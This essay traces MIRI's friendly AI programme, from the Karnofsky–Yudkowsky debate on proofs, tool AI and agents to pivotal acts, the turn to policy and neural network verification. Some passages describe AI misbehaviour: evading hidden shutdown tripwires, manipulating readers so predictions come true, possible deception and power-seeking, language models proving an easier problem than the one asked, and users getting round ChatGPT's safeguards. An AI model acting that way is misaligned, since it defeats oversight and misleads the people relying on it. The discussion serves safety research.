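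He saw several ways for this to happen. The formal goal might not match the values its programmers had in mind, or it might match them and those values might prove catastrophic. Even if the goal was fine, the AI's picture of the world might be wrong, and the mistake might not show until the AI had changed its surroundings a great deal. By the institute's own reasoning, a small error in any of these would be enough. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure, which rested mostly on the general observation that complex plans usually fail when they lack feedback loops. The makers of an AI that nobody can restrain would get only one attempt, so they could not learn from failures as engineers do with bridges and software.

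Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, accepted much of this and added other dangers, such as the possibility that an AI's values would shift when it revised its basic concepts. But he thought that not trying was worse, because an AI built without such work would almost certainly be unfriendly. He thought Karnofsky had shown only that a theory of friendliness could reduce the risk without removing it, which the institute already believed. This reply is fair, because a 10 percent chance of survival is worth a great deal if the alternative is none. The objection therefore counts against the programme mainly if some other approach does better.

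Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know in advance that so many capable people would miss something. He argued that human wishes are complicated, but not infinitely so, and that a finite number of traps can be found. He would be fairly relaxed about the outcome if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and faced no penalty for wrong guesses. This concedes a good deal, because Karnofsky had said the designers would not be free to guess wrong. Yudkowsky also agreed that most goals that look reasonable at first, and that someone could prove stable, would kill everyone, so most of the safety would have to come from proving the right thing.

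### The record of cryptography

Karnofsky illustrated his worry by quoting Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory. Dai was afraid that researchers would think they had proved a design safe, then discover that the proof or its definition of safety was wrong. He wrote that this happens often in cryptography, even after decades of work on proofs and definitions.

Cryptography is a useful comparison because its proofs have to hold up against clever opponents. MIRI reviewed some of this history in 2013. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption system could also efficiently split large numbers into their prime factors. People called the system "provably secure", although nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a message the attacker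 had chosen. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of RSA, another encryption system, by studying the error messages returned after failed attempts. Other attackers measure how much electricity a computer uses while it decrypts, and security proofs usually leave out this electricity use.

A system with a correct security proof can still be open to attack, because the proof covers only the attacks that someone thought to define. Jon Callas (2017), in *Security proofs prove non-failproof*, complained that cryptographers have no formal definition of security. His example was SSH, the standard method for logging in to a remote computer. It had what Callas called a "marvelous" proof, but Kenny Paterson's research group found a weakness. The proof treated each encrypted message as arriving whole, but real software reads it in pieces, and an attacker could learn something from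 how the software reacted to each piece.

Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature with a proof of its security, and two years later other researchers showed that it was easy to break. The mistake was in a four-page proof. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have collected major cases of this kind in *Critical perspectives on provable security*, beginning with OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for encryption. They also warn that altering a system just to make a proof work can make it more complicated and create new weaknesses that the proof doesn't cover. A designer who simplified or rearranged an AI to fit a tiling theorem could have the same problem.

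Proofs still have value despite these problems, and some leading cryptographers reject Koblitz and Menezes's criticism outright. After Victor Shoup found the gap in the OAEP proof in 2001, other cryptographers proved that the method is secure when combined with RSA, so a flawed proof doesn't always mean the system is insecure. MIRI drew a similar lesson from its own list of failures: "If we prove it correct, it might work."

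The most worrying part of the comparison for friendly AI is time. Cryptographers improved their definitions over decades because attackers kept breaking systems, and the world survived each break. Dai doubted that AI designers would have that long. They would also be defining something less well understood than security, and MIRI itself thought specifying friendliness was much harder because it involves so much philosophy.

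Computers can now check every step of a long proof, which removes most of the risk of ordinary mistakes, but they can't check whether the theorem is the one people needed. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a mailing-list post from January 2026, Derek Jones warned that AI systems sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one and prove that instead. An old programmer's joke on the same theme, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it," opens *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern.

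### How much risk a possible flaw adds

Probability theory gives a way to put numbers on this. In a paper about physics experiments and other unlikely catastrophes, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, started from a simple identity. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then:

*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*

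P(X | A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. A safety argument can give only this one of the quantities, because no argument can fully account for the chance that it is wrong.

Suppose an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster if its safety proof is sound and a 50 percent chance if the proof is flawed. If there is a 1 percent chance that the proof is flawed, the overall risk is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.5 percent. That is about five thousand times the risk with a sound proof, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the proof is flawed.

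| Risk if the proof is sound | Chance that the proof is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |

In this case, making the theorem a thousand times stronger hardly reduces the risk, while checking the argument better or designing the AI so that a flaw does less harm cuts it by a factor of ten.

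Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often arguments are flawed. One estimate suggested that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. This is a lower limit for serious flaws, since many bad papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divided the possible errors in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. In a proof of friendliness, the calculation would be the proof itself. The model would include the formal description of the AI, the people it is meant to benefit and the world around them. The theory would include the assumption that mathematics can capture an AI's aims. Machine checking helps catch errors in the calculation but does little to catch errors in the model or the theory.

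Models can fail even when experts know that lives are at stake. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics but had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The paper's best example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A safety analysis put the probability of this below two in a billion per year, but its argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, there was a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere, far larger than the risk the analysis had calculated.

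The analysis did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe that the Earth had been destroyed. They corrected the argument and still found that the risk was tiny. The experts' conclusion survived even though they had missed something important, which is a reason not to treat every flaw as a disaster.

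Ord and colleagues argued that more uncertainty can either raise or lower most risk estimates, but it can hardly lower one that is already close to zero. In their main example, a report puts a risk at one in a billion, and allowing for a possible flaw in the report raises the estimate to one in a million. They also applied the formula to their own paper and found that even if there were a 90 percent chance that their method was wrong, the estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

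Their remedy is to use several independent arguments, so that one can hold if another fails. Physicists did this when they assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes. They first argued that any black holes would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones without harm. If that was wrong too, the survival of very dense stars showed that the black holes could not consume the Earth quickly.

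A friendly AI would also need safeguards that still work if the proof turns out to be wrong. In a conversation with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute, suggested hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. A tripwire would help only if the AI didn't find it, and Tallinn acknowledged that the value of such tools was hard to judge so far in advance.

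The formula also makes Karnofsky's 90 percent look very demanding. If the AI is safe whenever the argument is sound, the total risk can exceed 90 percent only if the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance that a flaw leads to disaster are both above 90 percent. The history of cryptography and physics doesn't support such high figures for arguments in general. They make more sense as a judgement about this particular problem, that people are almost certain to define a good future wrongly and that with a powerful AI even a small error would be disastrous. But Karnofsky's conclusion doesn't need such a high number. If there is a 20 percent chance of a flaw and a 50 percent chance that a flaw leads to disaster, the risk is 10 percent, and few people would knowingly run a 10 percent risk of extinction if they could wait or find a safer design.

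### Is partial safety worth having?

If certainty is unattainable anyway, a less ambitious method might be better. In 2013 Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, who both wrote about AI risk, told Yudkowsky they would prefer a 40 percent chance of achieving 40 percent safety to a 10 percent chance of full safety. The first option gives 16 percent overall (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 10 percent for the second.

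Yudkowsky replied that when people guess 40 percent for something like this, the true figure is close to zero. He added that perfect safety had never been the aim. His first point matters more, because the comparison depends entirely on that guess. If success would bring 40 percent safety, the modest approach wins only if its chance of success is above 25 percent. If the true chance is 5 percent, it delivers 2 percent overall, well below the 10 percent it needs to win.

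Fox and Sotala assumed that safety comes in degrees, so that a roughly right design gives some of the benefit. Yudkowsky thought a design that was slightly wrong could lose most of the benefit, partly because small error rates accumulate when an AI changes itself many times. If he was right, "40 percent safety" might describe an AI that behaves well for a while and then fails. But his doubt about made-up percentages applies just as much to the 10 percent chance of full safety, because nobody had evidence for that figure either. The history of "provably secure" systems gives some reason to lower it.

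### Karnofsky's alternative: tool AI

Karnofsky believed a safer approach existed that did not depend on getting the theory right the first time. He called it tool AI, and used Google Maps as his example. Google Maps considers possible routes, scores them and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. An agent also works out which action scores best, but then carries it out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate these two steps, and can therefore have the system explain the best action to the user instead of taking it.

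He distinguished this from the "oracle" that other writers had discussed, a confined AI that has its own goals and answers people's questions. A tool would have no goals of its own, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone. It could still misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first. People could use a very capable tool to study friendliness and to test a proposed goal before giving it to an agent. That would supply the feedback missing from his scenario of the 100 experts. Since almost all software already worked this way, he thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, and he accused the institute of making AI more dangerous by concentrating on agents. This was one of his reasons for not recommending donations to the institute.

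Yudkowsky answered that the idea sounded simple only because Karnofsky had described it in English. In his conversation with Tallinn, Karnofsky had sketched a short program that went through every possible action, predicted the result of each and reported the best. No computer can check every possible action on a hard problem. Researchers took about thirty years to show that 20 moves are always enough to solve a Rubik's Cube, and they needed new mathematics and new programs to do it. A tool that could beat people at such problems would have to invent its own methods, and its answers would depend on those methods as well as on the question.

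Explaining a tool's answers is difficult too. Deep Blue's full reason for a chess move is a tree of possible continuations far too large for anyone to read. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people might have no way to check it. Programmers could reward the tool for giving answers that people understand and that come true, but that would also reward it for influencing its readers. If it told a patient who asked about a disease that death was certain, the patient might give up treatment and die, making the prediction accurate. For these reasons, Yudkowsky thought that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

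He also denied that most software waits for permission. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares in microseconds, because asking a person would cost too much or take too long. Muehlhauser made a related point: if six teams carefully built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. Karnofsky had already argued that a team reckless enough to release an untested agent to win a race would be unlikely to slow down and apply a theory of friendliness either, so security measures would be needed to stop it. That is a good objection to relying on theory alone, but it also means that tool AI would not be enough by itself.

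### Tools and agents in 2026

At first, Karnofsky seemed to have been right. The chatbots that became popular after 2022 answered questions about almost anything and left people to decide what to do with the answers. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a LessWrong discussion from eleven years after his post, credited him with partly foreseeing them. It also quoted Gwern's prediction that agents would eventually win because they would be more capable and worth more money, and noted that companies were already turning chatbots into agents as fast as they could.

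By 2026, agents are widely used to write and run programs, search for information and work through long tasks without asking a person to approve each step. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were right about the incentives, and Karnofsky was wrong to expect that tools would remain the normal form of advanced AI. He was right, though, that suggesting an action can be separated from taking it. The same language model can suggest a command for a person to run, or software can run the command automatically and feed the result back to the model. Unfortunately, this also means that anyone with a good enough tool can turn it into an agent with a modest amount of extra programming.

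Yudkowsky's argument about English has held up less well. MIRI's Nate Soares had illustrated the difficulty of specifying goals with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the workshop after being told to fill a cauldron. A machine that maximises the probability of a full cauldron might do the same, since more water always makes success slightly more certain. One contributor to the 2023 discussion pointed out that a robot running on a language model would probably just fill the cauldron and stop. Another explained that by imitating what people write, such models learn what people normally mean by an instruction, without anyone having to define common sense formally.

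That weakens the argument that a powerful AI must misunderstand what people want. But an AI that understands what people want may not always do it, and contributors to the same discussion still worried that AI systems might deceive people or seek power. Good behaviour on ordinary requests also doesn't prove that a system will behave well on unusual ones.

Karnofsky's point about feedback holds up better than his forecast about tools. Developers released a series of systems, watched what went wrong and changed the next version, rather than waiting for a complete theory and staking everything on one launch. But this kind of learning depends on people noticing mistakes and being able to undo them, and it has so far involved agents that people can switch off. His scenario was about an AI that nobody could stop, whose first serious mistake might be impossible to recover from. A company could keep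 people in control for longer by having them approve every important action, as with a tool, but this would sacrifice some of the speed that makes agents worth buying.

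## How far did the first research programme get?

Late in 2010, multifoliaterose, the LessWrong user who had questioned the Singularity Institute's priorities that summer, raised the more practical objection that nobody had divided the work on friendly AI into tasks that a researcher could start on. Making a sandwich is a task for someone with bread, peanut butter and a knife, but a problem for someone who must first find out how to get bread. Friendly AI looked like a problem in this sense, because most of what researchers needed to start was missing.

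multifoliaterose could imagine researchers finding ways to approximate AIXI, the ideal learner, on a real computer, so AI in general might already be a set of tasks. But getting an AI to recognise human beings as something special would depend on how the AI worked inside, and nobody knew that yet. It seemed more promising to copy the brain of a trusted and highly intelligent person into a computer, which researchers call whole-brain emulation.

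A visiting fellow at the institute replied that a group there had lists of hundreds of subproblems and was turning them into a roadmap, though it did not know which ones needed solving. A former fellow remembered that most people there had wanted to leave friendliness to Yudkowsky.

Vladimir Nesov proposed three specific steps. Researchers would first use decision theory to work out what information defines a decision problem and where an agent holds it. They would then find a way to extract that information from human beings, which would define what humans are trying to achieve. Finally, they would design an efficient program to pursue those goals. multifoliaterose agreed that people could work on the decision theory, but objected that the later steps were still as vague as before. Solid-state physics might also lead indirectly to safer AI, multifoliaterose argued, yet nobody called it friendly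 AI research. MIRI later followed roughly Nesov's route, and got much further with decision theory than with extracting human values.

Another commenter compared friendly AI with nuclear physics in 1939, six years before the atomic bomb, and wrongly said that nobody yet knew whether an atom could split. multifoliaterose read the history, found that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and decided to give less weight to expert pessimism. But Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, and within months physicists in Paris and New York had shown that each split released neutrons that might split more atoms, so physicists in 1939 had specific tasks to work on. Friendly AI in 2010 was more like nuclear power in 1933, when Leo Szilard had thought of a chain reaction but did not know which element could sustain one.

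The comparison also picks a success. As someone else in the discussion pointed out, people in 1939 did not know how to teleport either.

### The turn to mathematics

MIRI (2013) divided the subject into "philosophy problems" and "math problems". The philosophy problems, such as how to extrapolate human values, were so confusing that nobody could state them clearly. The math problems, such as the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for self-modifying systems, were clear enough for a mathematician to start on. MIRI hoped that the philosophy problems would eventually become math problems, as happened with the idea of information when Claude Shannon defined it mathematically in 1948. Meanwhile, it cut back its public outreach and concentrated on the mathematics.

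Its reasons were practical. Good philosophical work was hard to buy, but a mathematician might work on a clear problem without caring about AI risk. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had commented on one draft result within hours of its appearance on MIRI's blog. These are good reasons to expect faster progress on the mathematics, but they do not show that the mathematics was the part most likely to decide whether an AI would be safe. MIRI had postponed the part that multifoliaterose found most intractable.

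Thirty-five researchers came to MIRI's five workshops in 2013. Muehlhauser judged that the institute had published about as much friendly AI research that year as in all the previous years since 2000. The earlier total was small because outreach had taken up most of the institute's effort from 2006. At the end of 2013 it still had only one full-time researcher, Yudkowsky, and four other staff.

The workshops also showed that stating a problem precisely was not enough to get others to solve it. Participants were nearly all under 30 and did less independent work afterwards than Muehlhauser had hoped. Senior researchers often complained that MIRI's problems were not formal or clear enough to be worth their effort. And people who treated a problem purely as mathematics could spend all day on something very close to what MIRI wanted but useless for friendly AI.

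A deeper disagreement came out in October 2013, when Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser talked with three critics of MIRI's strategy, Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (who now heads the AI company Anthropic). MIRI (2014) later published the conversation. Muehlhauser thought the quickest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower programs. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make such a system friendly after building it. He would accept a learned component for something like vision, but he wanted strict control over any part that decided how the AI rewrote itself.

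Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later in a project developers could add safety measures. Amodei doubted that containing networks whose inner workings nobody could follow necessarily made an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky worried mainly that ten thousand successful runs in simulation would provide little evidence about the first run in the real world, because the conditions would be different.

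MIRI's choice of research depended on whether safety has to come first or developers can add much of it later. If it has to come first, it makes sense to work on the theory of ideal agents before anyone knows what real ones will look like. Otherwise, researchers would learn more by studying the machine learning systems that already exist. AI companies went on to build systems much like the one Muehlhauser described.

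MIRI set out its programme in 2014 in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, usually called the agent foundations agenda. Its stated aim was to develop theory that would make later systems easier to align. A summary in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* describes value learning, which means getting an AI to learn what people want, as a vital problem on which researchers were only starting to make progress. The turn to mathematics worked on the problems MIRI chose. The programme's best-known result, logical induction, followed in 2016 and answered a question for which nobody had been able to write down a satisfactory theory a few years earlier.

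### A limited AI and a pivotal act

At first, MIRI's researchers wanted a friendly AI that would carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes and look after the long-term future. They later called this a "sovereign". Some time around 2015 or 2016 they began to aim for something smaller. MIRI (2017) explained the new plan in a fundraising appeal, reasoning backwards from a good future to work that people could do now:

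1. Humanity needs a long, stable period to decide what a good future is, because anyone who fixed a vision of it in a hurry would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
2. Before that, somebody has to end the "acute risk period", during which advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe at any time.
3. The likeliest way to end it soon enough is a new technology, which an AI would help to develop by carrying out a small set of scientific and engineering tasks.
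4. This AI should have the bare minimum of ability for those tasks, because every extra ability makes it harder to align.
5. Its developers need a large enough lead over their rivals to spend time on safety, and they must understand what every part of the system is doing.
6. Researchers therefore have to find kinds of AI that people can understand this well, and steer the field towards them early.

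Yudkowsky calls an action that ends the danger a "pivotal act". The usual example is to "burn all the GPUs", the chips companies use to train AI. The LessWrong user jessicata, who took part in such discussions at MIRI, recalled suggesting that an AI could earn billions of dollars instead, and being told that it had to be something much bigger. Other candidates were advanced nanotechnology and copying human minds into computers. A pivotal act need not involve an AI, and some people use the term for an international ban on building superintelligence.

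In the discussion of his retrospective, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai, who had been arguing with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004, pointed out a flaw in the usual example. If an AI burned every GPU, companies would start making new ones the next day. Dai said Yudkowsky had a different act in mind and kept it secret, but Dai thought it had similar problems. To end the danger for good, an act would have to keep working for years or lead to an arrangement that did.

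By the time it changed its plan, MIRI no longer expected anyone to solve the whole problem of human values before the first powerful AI arrived. The new target was an AI with a narrow job, which would not need a complete theory of the good, so MIRI could avoid much of the philosophy. But the new plan raised a political problem, because somebody would have to control the AI during the act. MIRI's conditions for a suitable project included tight security, trustworthy leaders and a commitment to the common good, and it believed that no existing project met them all.

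### New foundations, mostly in private

In 2017 MIRI also began hiring software engineers for a new line of research, which Nate Soares, then its executive director, described in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018). Neural networks learn by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. The resulting network can work very well without anyone knowing how. MIRI wanted an alternative that was as widely useful but that people could understand from the start. It did not expect the new methods to match machine learning in speed or convenience, and Soares warned that they would not classify pictures of cats any time soon.

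Soares called the purpose of this work "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. A ten-year-old who asks what is left after subtracting infinity from infinity is confused in this sense. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in the same way, and students today avoid it because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on. Soares thought that AI researchers were still in a position like that of the mathematicians of 1700. He could not explain "optimization", or "aiming" an AI at a goal, without some risk of talking nonsense, and he wrote that MIRI was confused about how to name the alignment problem precisely.

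Eight years after multifoliaterose complained that the research lacked clear tasks, Soares largely conceded the point. But he thought the work was to find out what the tasks were, whereas multifoliaterose had seen the lack of them as a reason to work on something else.

In the same update, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it had a particular reason to release them. One worry was that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it does no harm. Probability theory alone cannot recognise a cat, but it was central to inventing the methods that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which its own insights would resemble. Researchers also reported that they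 thought more freely when they did not have to ask whether each new idea was safe to share.

Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get outside criticism. It also made MIRI's progress hard to judge. For instance, he mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, the question of how an agent can approve successors like itself. He said a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually," but outsiders could not check the solution until then.

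Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. The project was also moving too slowly for the time he thought remained. Some researchers left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work.

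The statement did not cover all of MIRI's work. Scott Garrabrant had just published Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that does not assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among one's hypotheses. Both projects continued the earlier mathematical research, but neither was a design for a safe AI. MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about most proposals from other groups.

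### From research to policy

MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. The main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that its staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to a halt.

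This was largely a judgement about time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind the early versions of ChatGPT, had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected human-level general AI within nine years. A problem that needs fifty years of work would not be solved by then, even if it is soluble. Policymakers and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of looked worse.

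Yudkowsky and Soares went further, and thought that people should not attempt technical alignment at all until they had found ways to make humans more intelligent. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities. She believed that research was still what MIRI did best, and that technical work backed by evidence would persuade regulators and AI companies better than philosophical arguments addressed to the public.

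By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) was setting up several new teams to carry out the strategy. The institute had set out to build the first superintelligence, but it now works mainly to stop anyone from building one. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states what they expect if superintelligence is built with anything like current methods. MIRI also drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. It entered 2026 planning to expand this work and continue only a small amount of alignment research.

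### Was it a bad plan from the start?

In his retrospective, Dai argued that MIRI's plan of about 2013, to build a world-altering friendly AI, was bad even on the evidence of the time, and would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy. MIRI's defenders can say that nobody knew how hard alignment was until somebody tried, but Dai's objection doesn't depend on how hard it was.

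Dai's main reason is what he calls "illegible" safety problems, dangers that are hard to notice or to explain to others. A small team working fast and in secret could never be confident that it had found them all, so it would either never switch the AI on, which would make the project pointless, or switch it on recklessly. Dai was especially worried about philosophical mistakes. Yudkowsky had relied on his own theory of what morality is, and Dai had once asked him how the rest of the team would catch his errors if he was its only philosopher. Dai would want thousands of first-rate researchers to examine such a design for years or decades, as cryptographers do with a new public standard.

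He also objected that success would have given a few people the power to change or destroy the world, and that most of the world would not have agreed to this if asked.

Finally, Dai argued that the plan predictably drew others into a race. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first heard of general AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel.

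Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued the other side, though he described his reply as about a quarter devil's advocacy. He distinguished Yudkowsky's attempt to build a friendly AI from his work telling people how important superintelligence would be. The talk and the introduction belong to the latter. Byrnes doubted that DeepMind's founders were trying to beat MIRI to anything, since they took a completely different technical approach and probably expected MIRI to fail. He accepted that the publicity may have brought superintelligence closer, but it also helped create the field of alignment, and in 2004 Dai himself had recommended warning people.

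Byrnes agreed that Dai's other objections described terrible problems, but he thought any group that built superintelligence would face them. Even a large international project would probably rely on doubtful philosophy, overlook hidden dangers and leave a few people with enormous power. As he understood it, MIRI had claimed only that its plan was less bad than all the others, so Dai would have to name a better plan to refute that claim.

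Dai's alternative was to delay AI and use cloning or embryo selection to raise a generation of exceptionally intelligent people, who would then work on the problem. Byrnes replied that today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than friendly AI, and that having more geniuses would probably speed up both. This is a serious objection to relying on intelligence alone, but it has less force against delay, which Dai's plan also included. MIRI's leaders have since come to favour much the same combination of a halt and smarter humans, which suggests that Dai's proposal deserved more attention at the time.

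Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, questioned whether MIRI had ever meant to build the system itself. He had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade, and in his experience they wanted to make progress on alignment, create a field that could help, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. He thought planning to take over the world was vastly different from advising whoever builds a powerful AI on how to use it well. After this exchange, Dai changed his wording from taking over the world to building a "world-altering" AI.

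The documents support different accounts of MIRI's intended role in different years. Its first stated purpose was to create a friendly AI. In October 2013 Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that since civilisation was not dealing with the problem, MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He added that the work did not have to happen in MIRI's basement, but that the project doing it had to have cared about safety from the beginning. By 2017 MIRI was writing about what some adequate project would need, and planned to share its insights with leading developers. MIRI's secrecy makes the years after that hard to judge. jessicata, who was there for some of the discussions, was not sure how large a part MIRI expected to play.

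### What one failure can show

Whether to fund more such work depends partly on which of Soares's three explanations for the failure is right. More money will not help if the problem was too hard, but somebody else might succeed if MIRI chose the wrong theory or carried it out badly.

A simple calculation shows how little the failure says by itself. Let p be the probability, before MIRI started, that a large and well-run effort could solve the problem by now, and let s be the chance that MIRI would have succeeded if so. After MIRI's failure, the probability that such an effort could have succeeded is

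*p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)*

Suppose p was 50 percent before the failure. If s was 5 percent, the failure lowers p only to about 49 percent, but if s was 50 percent, it lowers p to 33 percent. MIRI expected to have about twenty researchers in early 2020, when its team was near its largest, and even some of its early donors thought it would probably fail. A low value of s therefore seems right, and outsiders should not conclude much from the failure. People who thought MIRI had a good chance have reason to lower p further.

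MIRI's researchers often made progress within a few years on problems they could state mathematically. They made far less progress on specifying what people value, or even exactly what alignment is, and they eventually dropped the full version of friendliness as a first target. A team of any size would need those definitions to prove an AI friendly, and it isn't clear that a larger team would find them sooner. In MIRI's 2018 account, Soares suspected that some confusions can be resolved only after others have been, which would limit how much adding researchers could speed up the work. Nobody has tested this, because nobody has ever put hundreds of researchers on the question.

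MIRI's failure is weakest as evidence about today's AI. MIRI spent its most ambitious years looking for a replacement for gradient descent, and Soares wrote in 2018 that it was not particularly focused on deep neural networks. Companies later built their most powerful systems from those networks, so MIRI's record doesn't show how much anyone can prove about them.

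## Can anyone prove today's AI systems safe?

Nobody has proved that any general-purpose AI system is safe, or even stated the theorem such a proof would establish. Researchers can prove much narrower things about neural networks. They can also prove that a controller will keep a machine within certain limits, if their mathematical description of the machine is accurate. Since 2023, some leading computer scientists have argued that proofs like those for controllers could eventually make very powerful AI safe, and a British government agency has funded an attempt.

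### What people can prove about a neural network

A trained network is a fixed calculation, so one can try to prove that its output meets some condition for every input in a given range. Testing checks only some of those inputs, while a verification tool has to cover them all. Many tools work through the network one layer at a time, calculating limits on each neuron's value. If the limits on the final output meet the condition, this proves the condition holds for the whole range. If they are too loose to tell, the tool divides the range into smaller pieces and tries again, which can take too long to be practical on a large network.

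A standard test case is ACAS Xu, an experimental system for preventing aircraft collisions. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 adjustable numbers. Researchers have proved that most of these networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is near, straight ahead and approaching.

Research teams compare their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Its benchmarks have included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million adjustable numbers, more than ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But for VGG-16, the tools try to prove only that a small change to some of the pixels in one particular picture won't change the label. Such a proof doesn't show that the label is right, and it doesn't cover any other picture.

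Proving a language model safe is hard partly because the largest models have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers or more. It is also hard because there is no agreed property that defines safe behaviour. Requiring that small changes to the input leave the answer unchanged would not work, because adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that should alter the answer.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tried to shorten such proofs by first working out how a network does its job. They trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are about 17 million inputs, and a computer can try them all. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the network finds the largest number. They tried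 102 proof strategies on 151 trained versions of the network. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding, and a more accurate understanding gave a tighter guarantee. The main obstacle was small, patternless errors in each part of the network, because the proof had to allow for their worst combination. This result is very far from a proof about a chatbot, since a programmer could write the same function in one line.

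### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of designs that don't require anyone to understand the network. Each design has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states, in the terms of the world model, which effects are acceptable.
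- The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI or one of its outputs meets the specification if the world model is right.

In the basic arrangement, an output reaches the outside world only after the verifier approves it. Like Karnofsky's tool AI, this separates suggesting an action from taking it, but a proof checker replaces his human reader. The AI that makes the suggestions can be as opaque as any other neural network. Finding a plan and proving it safe may take enormous ability, but checking the proof takes only a short program that people can inspect.

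Dalrymple and colleagues want this because tests can miss serious faults. OpenAI had experts examine ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. The history of bridges is more encouraging. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

The paper grades each part on a scale, from versions that give almost no assurance to versions that nobody may ever achieve.

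| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that experts have fully audited, or one derived from the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of human judges, or English instructions that another AI interprets | Formal rules that people have audited, up to a complete statement of everything people might want |
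| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

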